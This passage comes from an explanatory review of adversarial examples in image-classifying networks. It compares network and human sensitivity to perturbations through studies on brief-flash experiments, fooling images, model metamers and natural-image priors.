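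Every practical model of p(x) is also a network trained on photographs, so part of the blindness argument applies to it. Guth and colleagues give an example with artificial data in 1,000 dimensions. Half the points come from a Gaussian distribution with a small variance and half from one with a larger variance, so they form two thin shells with almost nothing in between. A network trained only to match the score on these points learned it well on the shells but not between them. It therefore also got the relative density of the two shells wrong, which depends on the score along a path between them.

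Training on data with many levels of noise fills such gaps and corrected the error in this example. It exposes the model to unnatural images that an ordinary classifier isn't trained on. But these images are photographs with random Gaussian noise, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation and can pick one six standard deviations out along a single direction, which practically never occurs in that training.

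A density model's total probability must also equal 1, so raising the density of photographs lowers it elsewhere on average. Small regions elsewhere can still have high density. In Guth and colleagues' estimate, an average photograph of 64 × 64 pixels has a density of about 10^4,670, compared with 1 under a uniform distribution over all images. If the model gave the same density to a region of static images with a volume of 10^(−5,000), that region would contain only 10^(−330) of the total probability. No realistic training set or random sample from the model would reveal it, but an attacker following the gradient might find it.

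Combining the model with a separate classifier doesn't remove the problem. An attack on the combined system can succeed without fooling the density model if the perturbation survives purification and changes the label. Song and colleagues argued that few perturbations should fool both networks because their weights are independent, but this doesn't rule out such attacks. Yuezhang and Wei find that purifiers largely preserve changes along directions in which photographs naturally vary. Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold errors, such as a digit 8 without its tail, involve changes of this kind, and even a perfect model of p(x) would provide no basis for undoing them.

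## Why do people resist these images if they too have seen only natural scenes?

Human vision evolved among natural scenes, and every person learns to see in them. Nobody grows up looking at static labelled "not an object" or at photographs altered by following a gradient, yet people still recognize a lion in a slightly altered photograph and don't mistake static for an object. If seeing only natural images were enough to stop a learner from noticing their regularities, people should be as easy to fool as networks.

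People's resistance to these images is evidence against blaming the training images alone. The blindness argument also depended on the task, because a network that only has to choose between labels gains nothing from learning what all photographs share. People also use vision to reach for things and to anticipate how a scene will change, and learning those shared regularities may help with that. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which compares networks with the human brain, mentions networks' neglect of p(x), the distribution of natural images, as one of several proposed explanations of adversarial images.

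The comparison is also biased against networks. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's. The usual definition of an adversarial example also excludes any change that alters what people see, so people resist these images partly because of how researchers choose them. To test people, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, instead counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph.

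### What might protect people

| Possible protection | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Blur in the eye and noise in the neurons | Perturbations that people can see clearly should mislead them, and similar blur and noise should make networks robust |
| An evolved or learned model of natural scenes | People should be easier to fool where their sense of what looks natural is poor, and such a model should make networks respond more like people |
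| Feedback from later to earlier brain areas | People should be much easier to fool when they have no time for feedback |
| Learning from continuous experience instead of labels | Networks that learn this way should respond more like people |

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, suggest that people may miss some perturbations because of limits in their eyes and early visual system, not because of how they recognise objects. Some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. But blur in the eye can't be the whole reason people resist these images. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures 14.2 degrees wide. The finest wave in a 224-pixel photograph of that width has about 8 cycles per degree, and a person with normal sight can resolve about 30 at the centre of gaze, though acuity is much worse away from the centre.

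Noise in a person's neurons could matter more, because it changes which features are worth learning. It would lower the best weight on a faint feature, just as noise in the training images does. The person would then resist attacks on that feature without any model of p(x), but would also lose much of the feature's evidence about the label.

### Altered photographs in a brief flash

Elsayed and colleagues asked 38 people to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. Such a short view leaves the brain little time for feedback and the eyes no time to explore the picture. Because the researchers had no access to the brain, they built perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image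 as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, so they were visible, but people could still recognise the object if they had time.

As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used in the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images.

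People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones. The effect appeared in 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the difference in error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points. Its experiment has the same design and the same number of people in every group, so these are probably the same data.

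An upright perturbation might cause errors just by covering the parts of the picture that identify the animal. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choice was between cat and dog. People chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Covering doesn't explain this result, because hiding parts of an aeroplane wouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

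Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may protect people who have more time. They also suggest that these people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback can't produce. They didn't test either idea. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control. This 4.6-point gap is within the range for brief views, which weakens the case that feedback is the main protection. But different people took part, and Veerabadran and colleagues think that covered details may explain some of the effect.

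### Tiny changes and unlimited time

With smaller perturbations, people asked to name the object almost always get it right, so Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. The largest change to any pixel value ranged from 2/255 to 16/255.

The best-controlled version of the experiment used two copies of a photograph, one altered towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. People were asked to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain.

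Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, the 389 participants chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At a perturbation size of 2/255, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If each choice was either decided by the perturbation or made at random, the perturbation decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. Lapses of attention probably account for a little of the difference. This comparison is fairer than most because the attacker had no access to either the brain or the network under test.

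People don't share a network's random initial weights, so perturbations that only exploit leftover weights should not bias people's choices in the intended direction. The bias is evidence for the small-signal account. But researchers optimised the perturbations against several networks at once, which favours features the networks share over features specific to one, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary attacks contain evidence that people can use.

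Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images. They found that perturbations from a convolutional network and from a transformer both biased people's choices, so the effect does not depend on one architecture. In a direct comparison, people preferred the transformer's perturbations, which followed edges in the photograph more closely. The researchers reached their conclusion mostly by elimination, since they did not identify the statistics apart from edges. If they are right, the perturbations can influence people because people are sensitive to natural-image statistics.

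Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks can affect people much more strongly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations designed with these networks, but not with ordinary ones, strongly changed which object people saw, with a disruption of about 90% in one test. This challenges the assumption that people are robust to all small changes. However, most of the work limited only the perturbation's Euclidean size, which allows large changes in a small part of the picture. And if most people now see a different object, we can't tell from their answers whether the perturbation fooled them or turned the picture into one of that object.

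### Guessing a network's label

People can usually answer "none of these" to a fooling image, but an ordinary classifier can't. Zhou and Firestone removed this option for 200 people. They showed them 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, each with AlexNet's label and a label from another pattern, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, about 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

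Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this last figure says little about how much people agreed. Two matches out of 48 were enough to count as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with one match. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead, and ran new experiments:

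| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | AlexNet's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
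| Ten evolved patterns, new experiment | Four labels that suit the pattern | 28.5% | 25% |

For the last row, Dujmović and colleagues chose wrong labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the pattern. For example, AlexNet had called a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With random alternatives, agreement on the same ten patterns was 49.8%, apparently because people used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels. The network, however, was over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 labels. For new static-like images that the researchers made by following gradients, agreement was no better than chance.

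These results suggest that people see some of the features behind a network's answer but rarely see enough of them to pick out its label. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A classifier's p(y|x) can express only which label suits an image best. Rejecting all the labels requires something more, but not necessarily a model of p(x). A person might reject "volcano" because the picture has no mountain in it.

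### Images that only a network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created model metamers, which are images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph, and asked people what these images showed. The search resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels until one stage of the network responds almost exactly as it does to the photograph. The later stages depend only on this response, so their responses and the final label match too. A perceptual manifold, by contrast, groups images only by their final label. Feather and colleagues left out the natural-image prior because it would hide differences between networks and people.

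People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks, metamers from later stages were harder to recognise, and at the last stages people did little better than guessing. Many of these images looked like noise.

A network that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 scores must lose some information and give many different images the same scores. People also discard information when they recognise a lion from many angles. But these networks are insensitive even to changes that make the lion unrecognisable to people. Metamers show this insensitivity more directly than adversarial examples, which depend on a network responding too strongly to a small change. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, as we would expect if training leaves each network's response to unnatural images largely undetermined.

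Feather and colleagues tested four networks trained without labels to respond similarly to different crops of the same photograph. These networks' late-stage metamers were also nearly unrecognisable, so removing labels isn't enough protection on its own. But the networks learned from still photographs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from continuous experience.

Filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, together with noise during training, made AlexNet more robust to adversarial perturbations, which supports the idea that neural noise gives some protection. Another version of AlexNet, which blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, was equally robust, but people recognised its metamers much more often. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the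 more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a related claim in its title.

People may also have blind spots, but this method can't find them because it needs access to every response in the system. Feather and colleagues doubt that blind spots are inevitable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in neural networks.

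### Does a model of natural scenes protect people?

People know some regularities of natural images. Kersten's subjects, for example, could often fill in missing pixels from the surrounding ones. But this knowledge has gaps. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites studies in which people missed large inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections. It also describes the Thatcher illusion, in which an upside-down mouth and eyes look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice when the whole face is turned upside down. If a natural-image prior protects people, they should be easier to fool with upside-down faces than with upright ones. None of the experiments on altered photographs described here tested this.

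The closest test in networks used a very simple prior, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. When Feather and colleagues added this penalty while generating AlexNet's metamers, people recognised them more often, but less often than those of an adversarially trained network and far less often than photographs. A richer prior might make the metamers easier to recognise, but the network would still be insensitive to the same changes in an image.

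Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people resist perturbations better than networks do because they learn from richer experience, use vision for several tasks, represent scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections in the brain. As evidence, they cite networks that became more robust with more data, additional tasks or feedback connections. Training networks to match brain recordings can also make them more robust, but it doesn't separate the effect of a model of p(x) from the effects of everything else the brain does.

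In the experiments with perturbations from ordinary networks, people's answers shifted by only a few percentage points, and detecting even that shift required very brief views or forced choices. None of these studies shows that a natural-image prior keeps the effect so small.
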